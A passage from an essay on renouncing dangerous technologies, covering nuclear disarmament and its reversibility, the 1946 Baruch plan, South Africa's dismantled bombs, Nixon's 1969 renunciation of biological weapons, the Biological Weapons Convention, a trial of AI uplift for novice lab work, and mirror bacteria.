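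The same difficulty endangers a holder that has pledged only conditionally not to rebuild and counts on being able to do so. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in* quotes an analyst named Ford, who warns that a former nuclear power may find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence. Such a holder could easily overestimate how quickly it could respond to a rival, since it could test its rebuild time only by starting to rebuild.

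### Making disarmament hard to reverse

Most of this forgetting would happen by accident, as people retired and papers went missing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers how a government could bring it about on purpose. He treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A state that takes its warheads apart but keeps the pieces and the factories can easily reverse course. Giving up every means of making warheads would make that much harder, and limiting the civil nuclear industry would make it harder still. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, because a state determined to rebuild whatever the cost could probably do so eventually.

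In Ritchie's framework, a nuclear weapons programme combines four elements: materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Materials include factories as well as uranium and plutonium. Competencies include tacit knowledge. Meanings are the beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary or prestigious, and institutions are the organisations and routines that keep the work going. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but everything else remains, and strong decline, in which the materials and the people who understood them are gone. A state can restart fairly easily after weak decline, but only with great difficulty after strong decline. Fogbank was roughly a case of strong decline in one small part of an otherwise intact programme.

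Ritchie pays as much attention to what a weapon means to people as to the skills needed to build it. He points out that Britain would find it hard to make slavery or chemical warfare respectable again, although it has practised both. He also wants governments to create new institutions to manage the end of a weapon, as they did for nuclear testing with a treaty organisation and a worldwide monitoring system. A government can begin either kind of change at once, which is an advantage over waiting for experts to die. But public attitudes can change back in a crisis, and changing them does not lengthen the time needed to rebuild the weapon.

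Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers had less reason to make a career in them. The Pentagon absorbed its nuclear agency into a larger one with three other main tasks. Critics complained of "structural disarmament", and the government then acted to reverse the decline. Ritchie uses the case to show how a weapons programme could break down, but it shows at least as clearly that a government can stop the process while it still wants the weapons. He acknowledges that his analysis is speculative, because no long-established nuclear power has yet disarmed.

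The laboratories, meanwhile, were trying to pass on their knowledge without nuclear tests. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes designers training newcomers through simulated tests and looking for ways to use data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for years. Even replacing the glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. Preserving this knowledge took continual work, and a state that meant to keep its pledge could stop funding it.

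### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If AI models could teach practical skills to people who have no expert to learn from, forgetting would matter much less. The best test of this is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters turned off.

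The core sequence consisted of three tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, but this difference was statistically significant only among people who had attended nearly every session. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group succeeded. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

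So few people finished that the trial could not give a more precise result. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The designers also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could run a whole project alone. Two funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though neither had authority over the design.

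Tacit knowledge alone does not explain the results. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Video may therefore preserve some of the skill that written records do not, and a state that wanted to forget a technology would have to consider its films as well as its documents.

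Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. These are errors of explicit knowledge, which better models could correct. Hong and colleagues mention newer tools built for biology that make fewer such errors, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what beginners could do with current AI.

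It is even weaker evidence about a former holder, which would employ trained scientists. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and some researchers have already used AI to speed up their work. These scientists could probably use AI to search old records and plan experiments, which would shorten rebuild time. But AI could not retrieve knowledge that nobody wrote down. For a material like Fogbank, for which few records survived, it could suggest approaches, but the scientists would still have to test them.

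## What makes a pledge never to rebuild believable

A holder that gives up a weapon can build it again as long as its experts are alive. *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academy of Sciences, 1997) considers a world in which every state has destroyed its nuclear warheads. It estimates that in an emergency, the former nuclear powers and probably a dozen other countries could each make a dozen simple bombs in as little as a few months, even if they had not prepared. A hundred modern hydrogen bombs might take several years even with preparation. A few months seems too short for a country whose designers died long ago, but a rival judging a new promise would have to take that estimate seriously.

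A promise can fail because the holder never meant it, as when the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly went on making them. It can also fail because the holder meant it but later changes its mind, perhaps because it has a new enemy or a new government. The American physicists who kept changing their minds about the hydrogen bomb seem to have been sincere each time. Proof of good faith helps only against deliberate cheating. To guard against a change of mind, the holder has to make rebuilding slower, more visible or more costly.

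### Steps that a cheat would avoid

Evidence of good faith must be hard for a cheat to give. Suppose a rival thinks the holder is equally likely to be sincere or cheating. Both kinds would sign a declaration, so a signature should not change the rival's estimate. Now suppose the holder offers to let inspectors into any building at any time, and that 90% of sincere holders would do this but only 20% of cheats. The rival should then raise its estimate that the holder is sincere from 50% to about 82%. If the inspectors were easy to fool, and 80% of cheats would let them in, the estimate should rise only to about 53%.

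Destroying the weapons is the most visible step, but a holder that keeps the materials and tools can soon assemble more. Destroying the tools and plans makes rebuilding slower, although outsiders can't confirm that nobody kept a copy of the plans. Giving up the uranium or plutonium makes the pledge more believable, because the material is very hard to replace and whoever receives it can weigh it.

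Inspectors can then look for material the holder kept back. The National Academy of Sciences committee thought no technical system could account for every weapon or every kilogram of material, so a former nuclear power might keep a few "bombs in the basement". O'Hanlon (2010), in *Thinking About Global Zero*, explains that shielded bomb material can be detected only from within a few dozen metres. Inspectors therefore need to know where to look, which usually takes a spy or a defector. The committee suggested that a treaty could oblige citizens to report violations and forbid governments to punish them for doing so. A sincere government would lose little by passing such a law, but a government that cheated would have to worry that anyone on its secret programme might report it.

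Fermi and Rabi proposed watching from abroad for tests that would reveal a broken pledge. This can replace inspectors only if nobody would trust the weapon without testing it. South Africa later built six atomic bombs and, according to its president, never tested one.

### The offer of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, and it offered to give it up. A board chaired by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its best-known scientist, drafted the first plan in March for a committee under Dean Acheson. The board wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and own all the plants that could make bomb material. The authority would distribute these plants among several countries. A country that seized the plants on its soil would give the others a clear warning.

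The board expected other countries to catch up within five to twenty years anyway. It admitted that sharing theoretical knowledge might speed up a rival by a year or so, or not at all. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, leaves most of the timetable to negotiation, including when the United States would give up its bombs. The board insisted only that the authority begin by getting control of raw materials. Plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the Americans would be ahead if the plan collapsed.

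Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that "simple renunciation" had failed before and that nobody would have faith in it alone. He wanted a working system of control, with punishments in place, before the United States stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and handed over its full knowledge of production. He also wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council veto to protect a violator.

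Baruch thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing. He worried that once the authority had plants around the world, a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. International control would therefore have shortened the time every member needed to build a bomb, but it would also have given earlier warning that a member was trying.

The punishments had to be believable too. After a discussion with Oppenheimer in April, John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, wrote that it would be a great strain for Americans to attack a country with atomic bombs just because it had broken the rules. He doubted that Americans would have gone to war over German or Japanese rearmament even if they had been officially told of it. If he was right, a country tempted to cheat might not have taken the penalties seriously.

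Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, describes a treaty under which countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks. The treaty made no provision for inspection. In July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

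Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of checking Soviet laboratories, while the Soviet army remained much larger. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, reports that President Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the inspections would have revealed the locations of possible targets.

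In July 1946 the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini, in front of the world's press and invited Soviet observers, and it kept making others (Wellerstein 2013, *Liminal 1946*). Stalin was unwilling to promise disarmament and inspection while this continued. The Americans could have offered to stop production as soon as inspectors reached the Soviet mines. They would have been little less safe, since they would have kept the bombs they had.

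It probably would not have been enough. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that the Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the delegation appeared to oppose any kind of control. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But his own crash programme was already under way, and he also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up the American ones. The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

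Oppenheimer and others thought Baruch's additions had wrecked the plan. Wellerstein finds many of them astute, because later arms control ran into the same problems of inspection and punishment. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had recommended a less guarded approach in September 1945. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he argued that whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered less than whether it was by then a willing partner. He admitted that approaching Moscow early meant gambling on its good faith. Soviet spies already had detailed plans of the bomb, so the gamble would have risked less than he feared, but what is now known of Stalin suggests it would have failed.

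### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa gave up its bombs without waiting for anyone else. In 2023 the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* still described it as the only state that had voluntarily dismantled a nuclear capability it had developed itself. Ukraine gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had built, and Libya gave up a programme that had not yet produced a weapon.

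According to President F. W. de Klerk, the South African government decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent. It completed six devices and left a seventh unfinished. According to a document in the Wilson Center's archive, which dates the first device to 1980, the government planned to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an outside force threatened the country, it would explode one underground to persuade the United States or others to intervene. Such a weapon was easier to give up than one that an army relied on every day, and by 1990 the government thought the threats in the region had diminished. None of its neighbours was trying to build a bomb.

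De Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989 and ordered its nuclear weapons programme closed. From early 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, workers took the bombs apart, recast the uranium, returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation for storage and decontaminated the production plants. A professor of nuclear physics supervised them and reported directly to de Klerk. On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to make nuclear weapons and to open their nuclear facilities to inspection. The treaty did not require South Africa to disclose its former programme, and the government kept it secret.

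When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in November 1991, they did not know that South Africa had built any bombs. They had to establish whether the country's declaration of its nuclear material was correct, meaning that everything on the list was there, and complete, meaning that nothing was missing from the list. Completeness is much harder to check. *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, an account by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes a complicated job that depended on South African co-operation. The inspectors measured the material, compared it with operating and accounting records from the time, and visited plants that had already closed.

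On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The Independent reported that he promised South Africa would never build such devices again and wanted to put its treaty undertakings "above doubt". The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), an intelligence brief written the next day, described the announcement as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. He could have wanted both. The announcement would have been better evidence of candour in 1991, before the inspectors had spent sixteen months asking about uranium. But it also gave the inspectors reason to ask many more questions, which a government with something left to hide would have wanted to avoid.

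The IAEA had never before checked that a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and von Baeckmann and colleagues report that it added weapons experts to the inspection team. *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, a news item written during the investigation, reports that South Africa said it had already destroyed the components, drawings and computer software. Destroying the drawings would have made rebuilding harder, but it also made the pledge harder to verify, because the inspectors had not seen it happen and could no longer use the drawings to check what remained. A holder that wants its pledge to be believed should therefore invite inspectors before it starts destroying things, if it can do so without teaching them how the weapon works.

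The uranium became the most important evidence. If the enrichment plant could have produced much more than South Africa had declared, the rest might be in hidden bombs. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium was consistent with the declared amount. Any such estimate has a margin of error, so this did not prove that none was missing. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed on 19 August 1994 that the six devices and the unfinished seventh had been dismantled. It had found no sign of sensitive components that South Africa had neither destroyed nor converted to peaceful use.

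Some independent researchers still doubt that South Africa disclosed all of its uranium production or the foreign help it received. In 1995 a book claimed that the country had made 24 devices and moved some to Israel. According to South African History Online, President Nelson Mandela answered that people connected with the programme had assured his party that everything had stopped. This was weak evidence, because those people would have been lying if the book was right. The uranium accounts are better evidence, because 24 devices of the same kind would have needed about four times as much uranium as six.

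South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs. De Klerk told parliament that the investment in enrichment had not been wasted, since the country was using the technology to make medical isotopes and reactor fuel. Keeping the uranium meant South Africa could rebuild much faster than if it had sent the uranium abroad. Many of the people who had built the bombs were also still alive. Inspectors could watch the uranium and would probably have noticed if the government took some for weapons, but they could not have prevented it.

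The pledge has become more convincing because a different government kept it, though a rival in 1993 could not have known that this would happen. Mandela's party had been the enemy of the governments that built the bombs, and it had made no promise in 1991. It could have reconsidered the pledge when it took power in 1994. Instead, in 1995, South Africa joined a group of countries that restrict nuclear exports. In 2002 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access (Heinonen 2014, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*).

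### Whether to keep a right to rebuild

South Africa promised never to build nuclear weapons again, whatever other countries did. O'Hanlon thinks the major powers should not go that far. He supports a treaty to destroy all nuclear weapons, but only if it lets countries rebuild a modest arsenal in an extreme emergency. He argues that a permanent ban assumes more knowledge of the future than anyone has. Countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan, might also respond to one by building their own bombs.

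O'Hanlon would write several exceptions into the treaty. A country could rebuild if another broke the ban, or if somebody developed an exceptionally lethal pathogen. He suggests that genocide with conventional weapons might also justify rebuilding. A country could take intelligence about a suspected violation to the Security Council before the violator had finished a bomb. The United States would keep dormant facilities, perhaps at Los Alamos, so that it could assemble a team and make a modest number of warheads within months. It would also declare in advance that it might rebuild in self-defence even if the Security Council rejected its evidence.

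These exceptions would make the pledge easier for a cautious government to sign, but they would also weaken it. A country that can act on its own intelligence after the Security Council has disagreed is close to promising not to rebuild unless it thinks it should. A government that wanted to rebuild for other reasons could claim to suspect a neighbour. A conditional pledge is easier to believe if the condition is something other countries can see for themselves, such as a test or an inspectors' report.

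O'Hanlon opposes keeping stocks of bomb material ready for use, because that would keep nuclear weapons at the centre of military planning. He would keep robust plans for rebuilding, but not necessarily the facilities and materials. Without them, it would be difficult to make warheads within months unless a civilian industry could supply the material.

Other writers see readiness to rebuild as a way to enforce the ban. Jonathan Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence" in *The Abolition* (1984), and the National Academy of Sciences committee describes how such an arrangement might work. States would keep their weapons factories, or even components, under international monitoring. If one state tried to use them, alarms would alert the others, which would assemble and disperse weapons of their own. Cheating would bring no lasting advantage, so states would have little reason to try it, or to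 hide a few bombs in case others had. States would need to protect the factories from a surprise attack, perhaps by burying them or building them at many sites.

Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on nuclear strategy, thought this kind of readiness was the main danger of a disarmed world. He argued in 2009 that states without nuclear weapons would prepare to rebuild them very quickly, so any serious crisis could start a race in which the first to finish might threaten or attack the others. The National Academy of Sciences committee shared this concern and added that legal weapons work would give a cheat useful skills and make illegal work harder to spot. But it thought some deterrence would survive even if states made no preparations, because each would know that a long war might end with the other side building a bomb.

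Some of the disagreement is about timing. If state A starts to rebuild in secret and state B notices after a delay d, then starts at once, A has the only bombs for a period of d + T_B − T_A, where T_A and T_B are the times each needs to rebuild. If both need the same time, A's lead equals the delay d. When both need three months and B notices after one, A's lead is one month, and B and its allies have two months before A finishes in which to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack A's factories with conventional weapons. When both need two years and B notices after six months, A's lead is six months, but B and its allies have eighteen months to respond.

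Schell's side has to show that a lead of about a month is worthless, which is plausible if B's factories could survive an attack and B would not give in to threats. Schelling's side has to show that a frightened government might gamble on such a lead, or start rebuilding because it wrongly thinks others have started. Schelling's argument seems the stronger of the two when rebuilding takes weeks, but it is much weaker when rebuilding takes years, because few crises last that long.

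A sole holder could also rebuild in months, while its rivals, which have never built the weapon, may have a T_B of many years. If the holder cheated, it would be alone with the weapon for most of that difference, and its rivals could not deter it by threatening to build their own. The holder could close this gap by teaching them what it knows, which is roughly what Lilienthal's board proposed to do through an international authority. Otherwise it would have to give up its materials and let its skills disappear until rebuilding would take it as long as building would take them.

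## Renouncing a technology so that others will not pursue it: biological weapons and mirror bacteria

If the holder of a dangerous technology has one powerful rival, its main question is whether that rival would match its restraint. In the summer of 1963 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, then a consultant to the American government's new arms control agency, thought of a reason for restraint that had more to do with all the other countries. The agency had asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead.

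On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, Meselson asked why the army made anthrax. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls a colonel answering that as a strategic weapon, meaning one for attacking a whole country, it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make it. Very few countries could afford hydrogen bombs, which suited the United States. He compared developing a weapon that did similar damage for very little money to selling hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece, because it would show poor countries how to threaten the United States.

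Meselson calls this argument irrefutable, but it depends on what was holding other countries back. He thinks it was mainly a lack of interest. He says "the rate-limiting step is a decision to have biological weapons", and that a government that has decided to have simple ones will not find them very difficult to make. If he is right, an American programme would do harm by making the idea attractive, even if every technical detail stayed secret. But he may underrate the difficulty. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Where skill is the obstacle, the danger comes less from a holder's example and more from the people and methods that leak from its laboratories.

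The United States was also not a sole holder. According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), both it and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. Meselson's argument was about countries that had neither kind of weapon, so it gave Moscow no particular reason to stop.

### The review of 1969

The papers Meselson wrote inside the agency had little effect for several years. Then Richard Nixon won the presidency and chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger had worked in the building next to Meselson's at Harvard, and they had become friends over lunches. When they met by chance at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson promised him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about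 a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to Nixon and later told Meselson that it had made a big impression.

The government had more pressing reasons to look at the subject. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and members of Congress were asking what else the army was doing. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for a review, and the White House ordered one on 28 May 1969.

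Officials from several departments said the United States could keep lethal biological weapons, keep only those meant to make people temporarily ill, or do only research. If it chose research, it would have to decide whether to study attack as well as defence.

One reason they listed for keeping a lethal capability was that it might help deter other countries from using such weapons. Another was the fear that restarting closed production plants would take too long if the government needed them. But nobody could be sure how far a disease would spread after an attack, and the United States did not seem to need biological weapons to deter a biological attack, because it had nuclear weapons.

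The fear of rebuilding too slowly and Meselson's argument that a poor country could make these weapons easily can both be right if they are about different weapons. Otherwise they conflict, because the United States could presumably rebuild quickly what a poor country could make easily. A crude weapon for frightening a city might take little time, but American officers wanted to know in advance what an attack would do, and reaching that standard had taken them about 25 years. Meselson remembers that the armed services were reluctant to buy any weapon from Fort Detrick because planners could not say how many aircraft to send. To find out for tularemia, the army infected hundreds of volunteers, Seventh-day Adventists who refused to fight but were willing to serve as test subjects, and then cured them with antibiotics.

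The president's science advisers recommended giving up the weapons and destroying the stocks. That September, Meselson circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, which the United States had signed but not ratified. Laird also favoured ending the offensive programme. The main opponents were the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Meselson thinks they disliked giving up anything at all and would have called any ban a bad precedent.

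On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. He limited American work to defence, ordered plans for disposing of the stocks and supported a British draft treaty. He did not make any of this conditional on Soviet actions. The secret order he issued the same day, listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, still allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents when planning defences required it. The exception was reasonable, but a foreign intelligence agency watching Fort Detrick could not easily have distinguished such research from early work on a new weapon.

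### Nerve gas and botulism

The decision left out toxins, which are poisons made by living things such as bacteria and snakes. Chemists can make some toxins without the organism, so officials could argue that toxins were chemical weapons. Nixon had promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he had not given them up.

In Meselson's account, the State Department wanted to renounce all toxins, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all of them, and Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists had made. Kissinger recommended Laird's position, and Meselson guesses that he did so because he needed Laird's help on other matters. The rule would have been hard to enforce, because nobody on a battlefield could easily tell whether chemists had made a toxin.

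Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, that dealt mostly with military matters, such as the weight of artillery shells. He added a section on the president's credibility, quoting the *Washington Post*, which had asked how Nixon could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president, who did not much care about toxins.

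The man whose paper won told this story second-hand, more than fifty years later. But it isn't very flattering to him, since it means his technical work made no difference.

### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

The official explanation was that biological weapons were unpredictable and might get out of control. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it had finally succeeded. This makes it harder to believe that he gave up the weapons because they did not work. The government then spent about three years destroying its stockpile, which counts against Meselson's impression that the army never adopted a biological weapon as standard equipment.

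But the official explanation would have been useful even if it was false. A president who wanted to discourage other countries from developing biological weapons would be unlikely to say that the weapons were cheap and effective. Meselson himself recommends telling people that such weapons are unpredictable and may backfire. So Nixon's words are compatible with Meselson's argument, but they are not much evidence that it persuaded him.

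Another explanation is domestic politics. The war in Vietnam was unpopular, and critics were attacking the army's use of tear gas and herbicides there. Nixon could win praise for giving up biological weapons while keeping both. The toxin decision fits this explanation, because an embarrassing newspaper editorial seems to have influenced it more than any military consideration. Nixon also thought he could do without biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

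These explanations mostly answer different questions. Nuclear weapons explain why the opposition was weak, and politics explains why Nixon took an interest in 1969 when his predecessors had not. Neither explains very well why he supported a treaty binding other countries, and Meselson's argument is most useful for explaining that. The argument probably persuaded some of the officials who wrote the papers, and Nixon probably had simpler reasons for agreeing with them.

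### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both chemical and biological weapons until 1971, when it accepted a separate treaty on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons or toxins for hostile purposes. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Despite promising "never", a member can withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

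Meselson thinks such a treaty is worth having even without inspections. He credits the argument to a friend who negotiated on chemical weapons for the Soviet Union. A committee usually decides whether to start a secret programme, and it will include somebody from the foreign ministry. With a treaty in place, that official can ask what would happen to other negotiations if the programme were discovered. Heads of government need to believe each other, and Meselson mentions how much President Eisenhower suffered after repeating a false cover story about an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down.

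The Soviet government's conduct is the strongest evidence against this theory. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and around the time it signed the convention it decided to expand the work greatly. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines. Ken Alibek, once its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and wrote that about 60,000 people had worked on Soviet biological weapons at the peak. Selling a book gave him a motive to exaggerate, but an earlier defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had also described a very large programme, and Western visitors later saw some of the sites.

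In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but after the Soviet Union collapsed he led a team to the city, and in 1994 they published evidence that the anthrax had travelled through the air from the plant. The case is a warning about treaties without inspections, because a leading expert studying a deadly accident could not tell for more than a decade whether a member had broken the rules.

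The disclosure did less harm to Moscow than the man from the foreign ministry might have feared. Pasechnik defected in 1989. The British and American governments raised his information privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to damage relations with him while the Cold War was ending. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed and said he had banned it.

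### How Moscow read the American decision

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon. They knew the Americans had announced the destruction of their stocks and that many scientists had lost their jobs, but they assumed the American programme had moved somewhere more secret. Sakharov said something similar about how Stalin would have seen restraint over the hydrogen bomb. However, Alibek joined the Soviet programme after 1969, so he is a better witness to what its staff believed than to why the leadership expanded it.

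The Americans may have encouraged this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a continuing secret programme, presumably to make Soviet scientists waste their time. If Garthoff is right, one part of the government was destroying weapons while another was trying to persuade the Soviet Union that it had kept them. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) describes the renunciation as having unintended consequences, and this would be among the more serious ones.

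Some Soviet leaders may also have believed Nixon and seen an opportunity, because a treaty without inspections offered them a monopoly if the Americans kept it. But they had another reason to expand their weapons program that had nothing to do with Nixon. Scientists had just begun to move genes between organisms, and prominent Soviet biologists told the government that this would lead to new weapons and that their country was falling behind. The biologists also wanted money for their field, which had suffered badly under Stalin. The government would probably have listened to them whatever the Americans had done.

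Other governments started programmes after the convention. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, made biological weapons in the 1980s, and UN inspectors uncovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991. South Africa ratified the convention in 1975 but secretly ran a chemical and biological programme in the 1980s, alongside the nuclear programme it later gave up.

### What the pledge can take credit for

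Nixon's decision ended a large American programme, and the convention would probably not have been agreed without it. Britain had submitted its draft before he announced the decision, but a treaty that the United States rejected would have achieved little. The convention also changed what governments were willing to say. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all hid their programmes, and hardly any government since has claimed a right to biological weapons. A hidden weapon is of little use for threatening anyone or gaining prestige, so a government that would have wanted one for those purposes has less reason to build it.

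It is much harder to say how many countries would otherwise have built these weapons. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for twenty years, notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the convention a major part of the credit. Meselson, who has more reason than most to claim success, says only that the question is very difficult. Britain had stopped its offensive work by the late 1950s, well before the treaty, because it relied on nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that never built biological weapons may not have wanted them either.

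The pledge did not visibly restrain the Soviet Union. But Meselson had never argued that it would, and the Soviet Union already had the means to destroy the United States. His argument applies more to poor countries with enemies and no nuclear weapons. The pledge clearly failed to restrain Iraq, though Iraq was not poor. The successes are countries whose governments never decided to develop biological weapons, and they left few documents about this for historians.

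### The convention in 2026

In the 1990s members of the convention tried to add inspections. Meselson, who took part in one of the meetings, blames the failure partly on the trade association of American drug companies, which assumed that visits to factories would be bad for business. Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, later told him over lunch that he would have welcomed inspectors, because the valuable secrets were in the research laboratories. But his view doesn't show what the rest of the industry thought. The United States ended the talks in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put confidential information at risk. The first objection deserves some weight, and Meselson makes a similar point, that an inspection system people can easily dismiss as useless may encourage cheating.

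Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of its ninth session, on 21 August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a report's text, but every paragraph remains open until they agree on the whole report, and any one country can block it. Guthrie reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

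If the report succeeds, it will create a body to advise on science, another to help countries co-operate, and a group to discuss verification, but it will not create inspectors. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, and a full conference of members will consider the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

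### A pledge made before the thing exists

When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, they had been around for decades. Scientists knew that they worked, the American army had a stockpile, and the Soviet Union could suspect that some of it had not been destroyed. A group of biologists has recently tried to arrange a renunciation of mirror bacteria before anyone makes them.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that, like left and right gloves, are mirror images and cannot replace each other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because everything would have to reverse at once, but scientists might one day build one.

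In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for research that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, 38 scientists advised everyone to stop working towards mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had held the creation of such bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

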